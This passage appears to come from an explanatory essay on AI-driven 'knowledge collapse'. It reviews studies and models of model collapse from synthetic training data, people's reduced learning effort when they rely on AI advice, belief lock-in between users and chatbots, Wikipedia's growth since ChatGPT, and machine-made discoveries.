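How often errors can travel this route depends on how much of the web language models write. In October 2025 the marketing company Graphite ran a detector over 65,000 English-language articles and estimated that models had written about half of the new ones. That share had stopped growing about a year earlier. These articles reach fewer readers than the share suggests, since Graphite estimated that they made up about 14% of the articles ranking in Google's results and 18% of those that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited. Detectors make mistakes, especially on text that a person has edited, and the figures are more than a year old. For more specialised sources, *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (Nettasinghe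 and Zhao, 2026) cites estimates that language models helped to write 13.5% of the biomedical papers submitted in 2024, and that GitHub's Copilot assistant generates about 46% of its users' code.

### When models learn from models

Model collapse is the degradation of a model trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024) reproduces an example from Shumailov and colleagues, who prompted a small language model with a passage about medieval church towers. The original model continued with a muddled paragraph about church architecture. After nine rounds of training on earlier models' output, the model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

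Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, measured what goes missing along the way. Le trained a simple word-predicting program on 30,000 words of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then trained each later generation on the same amount of text, made up of the previous program's output and fresh sentences from the book. After 12 generations, the training text had kept these shares of its original coverage of rare words:

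| What each generation trained on | Coverage of rare words left |
|---|---|
| Only the previous program's output | 20% |
| 10% fresh human text | 49% |
| 30% fresh human text | 75% |
| 50% fresh human text | 86% |
| All earlier text, kept and added to | 100% |

Chance alone explains nearly all of the loss. A word that appears once in 30,000 words has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 30,000, and once it is gone, only fresh text can bring it back. Le used word frequencies to predict coverage to within three percentage points, without fitting anything to the results.

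The last row of the table is the usual reply to fears of model collapse. Developers keep old text, so human and synthetic writing accumulate together. This is a good reply if the world stays the same, but Le's work points to two weaknesses.

Developers filter their training text for quality, and filtering can reduce variety more than copying does. When Le trained each generation of a model only on the half of the previous generation's output that most resembled human writing, coverage of rare words fell to 2%. A filter that favoured rare words kept coverage at 56%, but the model became worse at predicting real text. Deciding which minority views a chatbot should mention involves a similar tradeoff between breadth and quality.

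An archive also grows old. Suppose that fresh human writing supplies a given fact to the next generation with probability φ, that copying from the previous model preserves it with probability σ, and that the world makes it out of date with probability u. In the long run, the share of facts that the models hold correctly is

q = φ / (1 − (1 − φ)σ(1 − u))

If φ is 0.2 and σ is 0.95, the models hold 83% of facts in a world that never changes. If a tenth of facts change in each generation, they hold 63%. Le tested this by teaching a small language model 2,000 invented facts that changed at a set rate. The model gave more outdated answers when the facts changed faster. Models that built on their predecessor's parameters remembered more when the facts stayed the same, but kept more outdated facts when they changed.

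Several models trained on each other's output may degrade less than one model trained on its own. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) describes an experiment that divided a fixed amount of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. In each of ten rounds, the copies trained on their shares and wrote new text, which was pooled and divided again for the next round. A single model predicted real text best for the first two or three rounds. Averaged over all ten, four models did best, or 16 when the experiment used a larger version of the model. Replacing a tenth of the synthetic text with human text reduced these differences but did not remove them.

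Hodel and West attribute this partly to each model learning things from the others' output that its own output would not contain. But splitting the text also gives each model less synthetic text to train on in each round, which slows its decline for a reason unrelated to variety. The experiment also differs greatly from the real market, where companies train very large models on overlapping text.

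Developers can therefore detect model collapse in their own tests and largely avoid it by keeping good archives and paying for new writing. Knowledge collapse concerns people, and even a perfectly preserved archive doesn't help them if they no longer think it is worth reading.

### Learners who settle for the centre

Peterson simulates people who make that decision. In the blight example, everything worth knowing would lie along a line, with copper sprays near the middle and early planting on the north slope far out to one side. The true distribution is a bell-shaped curve with long tails. In each round, 25 people choose between three options. They can do their own research, which gives them a random draw from the whole curve. They can use AI, which takes less effort but draws only from the middle of the curve, within 0.75 standard deviations of the average, or they can do nothing.

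Everyone's draws then feed into public knowledge, which is a smoothed curve through the 100 most recent draws. A person's reward depends on how much her draw moved public knowledge closer to the truth, much as an inventor earns more from a patent on something new. She can't know the reward in advance, so she chooses based on each option's recent rewards. This counteracts the narrowing in the simulation. If everybody uses AI, public knowledge loses its tails, draws from the tails become more valuable, and people who notice go back to doing their own research.

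To measure the damage, Peterson uses the Hellinger distance between the public curve p and the true curve t, which runs from 0 for identical curves to 1 for curves that don't overlap:

H = √(½ ∫ (√p − √t)² dx)

With no discount on AI, the distance from the truth after nine generations was 0.09. It rose to 0.22 when AI was 20% cheaper, which Peterson reports as 2.3 times further from the truth, and to 0.40 when AI was half price. In this simulation, a modest saving is enough to overcome the brake.

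The result depends heavily on how narrow the AI's draws are. A limit of 0.75 standard deviations cuts off more than two fifths of the curve, but when Peterson moved the limit to two standard deviations, which cuts off only about 5%, the effect nearly vanished. Chatbots' answers have grown more varied since 2024, which would move the limit outwards. To test how narrow they were at the time, Peterson asked four chatbots what philosophers say human well-being depends on. Aristotle came up 4,779 times and the Persian philosopher Avicenna 83 times. Asking for thinkers from a named region raised the evenness of the answers from 0.55 to 0.86, on a scale where 1 means that every name appears equally often, so people can widen the AI's draws if they know what to ask for.

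The assumption about generations matters just as much. Every ten rounds, a new generation takes the current public curve as all there is to know, and both kinds of draw then come from this narrower curve. If everyone used AI and knowledge followed a normal curve, the spread would shrink to about 42% of the original with the first generation and about 17% with the second. Without new generations, the tails get thinner but the loss goes no further. The assumption is plausible for skills that people pass on only by practising them, but much less plausible for documents, because a farmer in 2060 can still find the 1987 bulletin if somebody has kept it and she thinks to look for it.

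The third influence is how quickly people notice what they are missing. When Peterson let them update their views of the two options faster, larger discounts did little harm.

The simulation also leaves out the main benefit of easy answers, which is that more people learn. It fixes public knowledge at 100 draws, however many people are learning. Someone who learns about copper from a chatbot, and would otherwise have learned nothing, therefore counts only as one more draw from the crowded middle, even though she is better off by the standards of accuracy and individual breadth.

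### Advice that replaces effort

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) assume that AI advice is excellent and ask what happens when people stop making the effort to learn for themselves. A good decision needs general knowledge, such as how blight spreads, and knowledge of the particular case, such as the state of one farmer's field. A farmer who studies her field learns a lot about it and adds a little to what everybody knows about blight. Because that contribution is tiny, she ignores it and studies the field only for what she learns about her own case.

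The economists treat both kinds of knowledge as estimates, each with a precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error. X is the precision of shared knowledge and Y the precision of the farmer's knowledge of her own case. Y is the sum of what she knows at the outset (Y₀), what her effort e teaches her, and the precision of the AI's advice, τ:

Y = Y₀ + ae + τ

An estimate with precision z falls within one unit of the truth with probability G(z) = 2Φ(√z) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the simplest version, a decision succeeds only if both estimates are that close, so the farmer's payoff is the chance of success minus the cost of her effort:

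U = G(X)G(Y) − e^α/α

Shared knowledge then changes from one period to the next according to

X(next) = 1 / (Σ² + 1/(X + bIe))

Here, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, b is how much each unit of effort adds to the shared stock of knowledge, and Σ² is how much the world changes in each period. For example, diseases evolve and old advice stops working, so the stock becomes less useful if nobody adds to it.

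Under these equations, advice can help at first and harm later. Suppose X and Y are both 1. Each estimate is then close enough 68% of the time, so decisions succeed 47% of the time. If an AI raises Y to 4, the estimate that depends on Y is close enough 95% of the time, and the success rate rises to 65%. If people then stop studying and X falls to 0.25, the estimate that depends on X is close enough only 38% of the time, and the success rate falls to 37%, which is lower than before the AI arrived.

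A fall in effort does not by itself make shared knowledge collapse. Suppose Σ² is 0.5 and people's effort adds 1 to the precision of shared knowledge in each period. A stock of 1 then stays at 1. If AI advice permanently halves that effort, the stock sinks to about 0.78 and stays there. It keeps sinking only if the loss of shared knowledge reduces effort further. In this model it does, because knowing your own field is less useful if you don't understand the disease.

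### The threshold

How far people cut their effort depends on α. If the reward for a little more effort changes by 1%, effort changes by about 1/(α − 1) per cent. When 1/(α − 1) is below four, shared knowledge shrinks smoothly as AI improves and approaches zero only as AI's accuracy grows without limit. Above four, a community keeps renewing its shared knowledge unless that knowledge falls below a critical level, in which case the community loses all of it. Better AI raises the critical level, and beyond a certain accuracy a community loses all its shared knowledge however much it starts with.

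Four is a high figure, meaning that people would cut their effort by about a third if the reward for it fell by a tenth. Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate the real number, which must vary between activities. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) rightly stresses that the collapse depends on effort being highly responsive, and argues that summaries often omit this condition. The learning trials suggest both strong and weak responses. The pupils in Turkey used the chatbot as a crutch, while the students at Middlebury mostly worked for the full 35 minutes whether or not they had ChatGPT.

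Other models include a different limit on the narrowing. Le borrows one from the anthropologist Alan Rogers, who in 1988 studied animals and people that can either learn something themselves, with effort, or copy others without it. Suppose a right answer is worth £10 and finding it yourself costs £3. A free chatbot is the better deal as long as it is right more than 70% of the time. If its accuracy depends on people finding answers themselves, it will fall as they switch to the chatbot, until it reaches 70%. Both options are then worth £7, and nobody is better off than before the chatbot existed. Knowledge doesn't collapse, though, because some people always find it worth paying to learn. Le finds that the same holds when people can ask a language model, and that having people check its answers can be a stable way to avoid this outcome. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare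 through model collapse* (2026) adds the option of not doing the task at all, and finds that the effect on welfare depends on how strong the incentive is to do the task without AI and how badly the models degrade.

The main disagreement is therefore about whether learning becomes more or less rewarding as knowledge becomes less widespread. For Rogers and Peterson, knowledge becomes more valuable when few people have it, which draws some people back to learning. For Acemoglu and colleagues, learning becomes less useful as the common stock of knowledge shrinks, so more people stop. Both probably happen. Korean Wikipedia's editors responded to an influx of translated articles by collecting material on local towns, while experienced contributors left Stack Overflow at an accelerating rate.

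### Blurring the advice

More accurate AI advice raises welfare up to a point and then lowers it. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a regulator could hold accuracy at the best level by adding random noise to the advice. If shared knowledge is already low, the regulator would first ban AI advice until that knowledge had recovered, then allow advice up to the best level of accuracy. The ban would fail if shared knowledge had fallen so far that people would not rebuild it even without AI.

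The moratorium appears to do little harm in the model because the economists measure welfare by its long-run average, which gives no weight to any temporary period, however long. But patients and farmers would get worse advice during the moratorium, and they might judge the harm differently.

The margin for error is also thin. In very large communities, the best accuracy is 1/α of the level at which everything collapses. Because the tipping point exists only if α is below 1.25, the best accuracy is always more than 80% of that level. A regulator would have to estimate both levels for each field, and users could switch to a chatbot from another country. Blurring also reduces accuracy now, which people would notice, to protect a stock of knowledge whose decline they might miss.

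Acemoglu and colleagues' other remedy, pooling what people learn more widely through open repositories and good forums, for example, always raises welfare in the model, because the same effort then reaches more people. But it can't offset unlimited improvement in AI. The precision of AI advice that a large community can survive grows only with the logarithm of the community's size, so a community of 1,000 would have to grow to about a million to survive advice twice as precise.

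### What softens the result

Several of the model's assumptions make collapse more likely. In the basic version, AI gives only personal advice and has no general knowledge that people lack. Real chatbots explain how blight spreads as readily as they advise on a particular field, so Acemoglu and colleagues also let AI improve the pooling of knowledge. Shared knowledge still vanishes as AI becomes more accurate, unless pooling improves fast enough to outpace the fall in effort.

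They also let people separate the two kinds of learning, so that someone can study her own field without adding as much to public knowledge. This makes the tipping point harder to reach, because public knowledge falls less sharply when effort falls. If public knowledge grows only with the square root of effort, the critical value for responsiveness rises from four to eight.

MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers, notes that AI erodes collective knowledge without eliminating it in professions with mandatory training. This follows from the equation for X, because trainees who must make some effort whatever the chatbot can do always add something to the stock. In the example above, effort originally added 1 in each period. Adding a tenth of that indefinitely would hold the stock at about 0.40, or 40% of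 its original level.

### Beliefs that echo

A population could also keep plenty of knowledge but become fixed on a mistake. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that this happens when people and chatbots count the same evidence twice. Suppose Ben, a farmer, suspects that early planting works. Developers train a chatbot on conversations with farmers, including his, and it repeats his view to him. He takes this as independent support and becomes surer. The developers then train the chatbot on his more confident conversations.

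In their equations, N − 1 people each make noisy measurements of some quantity and tell one chatbot what they believe. The chatbot gives people's beliefs a weight λ₁ and they give its belief a weight λ₂, where 1 means trusting another's belief as much as one's own. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is above 1, the probability that they do is zero. With 100 people, it is above 1 when both weights are slightly more than 0.1. Evidence arrives at a steady rate, like one field trial a season, but above this threshold the influence of beliefs already in circulation multiplies in every round, so the earliest guesses end up outweighing everything learned later.

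This is less alarming than it sounds, because "false" here means anything other than the exact truth, so a group that began with good evidence could settle on a value very close to it. The danger also grows with the number of users, so any popular chatbot would meet the condition unless it gave each user almost no weight. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to place less trust in each member of a large group, and that fact-checking and the knowledge chatbots get from elsewhere reduce the danger. A group would also escape if its members realised that the chatbot was repeating their own views.

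The researchers looked for the loop in two places. In a simulation, 100 copies of a small language model held opinions taken from an online debating forum and consulted an "authority" that could see all their opinions. On each of four topics, the group ended up near one extreme. However, language models playing people may agree more readily than people do, and the researchers told these models to trust the authority.

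They then analysed a year of real conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT models. If the loop exists, the variety of users' messages should fall faster after the site switches to a new version trained on recent human text. On their main measure, which covers ideas about morality, politics and religion, the trend in variety turned downwards at all three switches they could study. But over the whole year, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5. When they followed the most active users individually, all six versions of the analysis showed a fall after updates, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage. A new version may attract different tasks or respond in a different style, and either could change what people type without changing what they believe.

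### A model fitted to Wikipedia

Among the studies discussed here, only Nettasinghe and Zhao's fits a model of the whole loop to a real archive. Their equations link the size and quality of the archive, the skill of people and of language models, and how often people consult the models. In simulations, a moderate amount of AI text made the archive larger and people more skilled, but slightly lowered quality. When AI wrote most of the material and people learned mainly from AI, everything declined together. The decline did not occur in a simulation with a stricter standard for accepting AI text, but the researchers had also raised people's rate of contribution fivefold in that simulation, so the result can't be attributed to the standard alone.

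For Wikipedia, they explained the number of new pages each month with

new pages = α_H × active editors + α_A × demand for AI × share accepted − pages lost

They fitted the model separately to the 33 months before ChatGPT's release and the 33 months after. The human coefficient α_H fell from 0.70 to 0.22, while the AI coefficient α_A rose from almost zero to 0.96. At first sight, this looks like AI taking over from human editors.

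But the researchers used Wikipedia's page views as a stand-in for demand for AI and did not measure any AI-written text. The fit therefore shows that after 2022 the number of new pages followed page views more closely and the number of editors less closely. Page views are a strange proxy, because people who switch from Wikipedia to a chatbot raise demand for AI and lower page views. The coefficients also aren't shares, so a value of 0.96 doesn't mean that AI wrote 96% of the new pages. The result is compatible with a growing role for AI, but counting pages written with known tools, as the study of Korean Wikipedia did, gives much stronger evidence.

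### When machines make the discoveries

Nearly all these models treat people as the only source of new knowledge. Peterson's AI can only repeat the middle of what people already know, which no longer describes systems that solve open problems in mathematics. Acemoglu and colleagues do allow for machine discoveries, and name formal proof checking as a field where AI can produce something truly new, because a program can verify each result. They add a term for such discoveries, τ_syn, to the equation for shared knowledge:

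X(next) = 1 / (Σ² + 1/(X + bIe + τ_syn))

As long as this term is above zero, shared knowledge can't disappear. It can still fall to a low level, and better personal advice still lowers it.

Mathematics is the best place to test this. The AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI announced in September 2026 plainly added to humanity's recorded knowledge. The 25 Fields medallists who signed that month's declaration doubted that people would come to understand much of such work. The equation leaves out this possibility because it assumes that everyone can use whatever enters the common stock.

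We can roughly account for machine discovery by counting only the part that people absorb. In the earlier example, people's effort added 1 in each period. Suppose instead that machines discover just as much while people contribute nothing. The stock of shared knowledge stays at 1 if people absorb all of it, but settles at about 0.40 if they absorb a tenth. In the second case, shared knowledge would be good enough 47% of the time instead of 68%. Combined with advice that is right 95% of the time, decisions would succeed 45% of the time, almost as often as the 47% before AI, without any effort from people.

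So by the standard of successful decisions, a large flow of discoveries could roughly replace what human learning used to supply, even if few people absorb them. People may not even need to. An engineer can rely on a theorem that only a machine has checked, and an AI system that knows both the general result and the engineer's problem can combine them itself. The model's central assumption, that personal advice becomes worthless when people lack general knowledge, would then no longer hold. Acemoglu and colleagues leave to future research the different question of whether new AI capabilities could stop personal advice from replacing so much human effort.

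The replacement fails if the standard is human understanding. Putting a theorem in an archive adds a document and a claim to the human knowledge graph, but it doesn't connect any person to the claim. A system that can prove a theorem may also be able to teach it, but people would still have to choose to learn it.

Most fields also can't check claims as easily as mathematics can. A program can verify a proof in minutes, but to verify that early planting works on the north slope, somebody has to plant a field and wait for the blight. Where checking is slow or expensive, Acemoglu and colleagues expect models' output to become self-referential. The claims that most depend on people to check them are therefore local and rarely written down, so chatbots are also least likely to have learned them.
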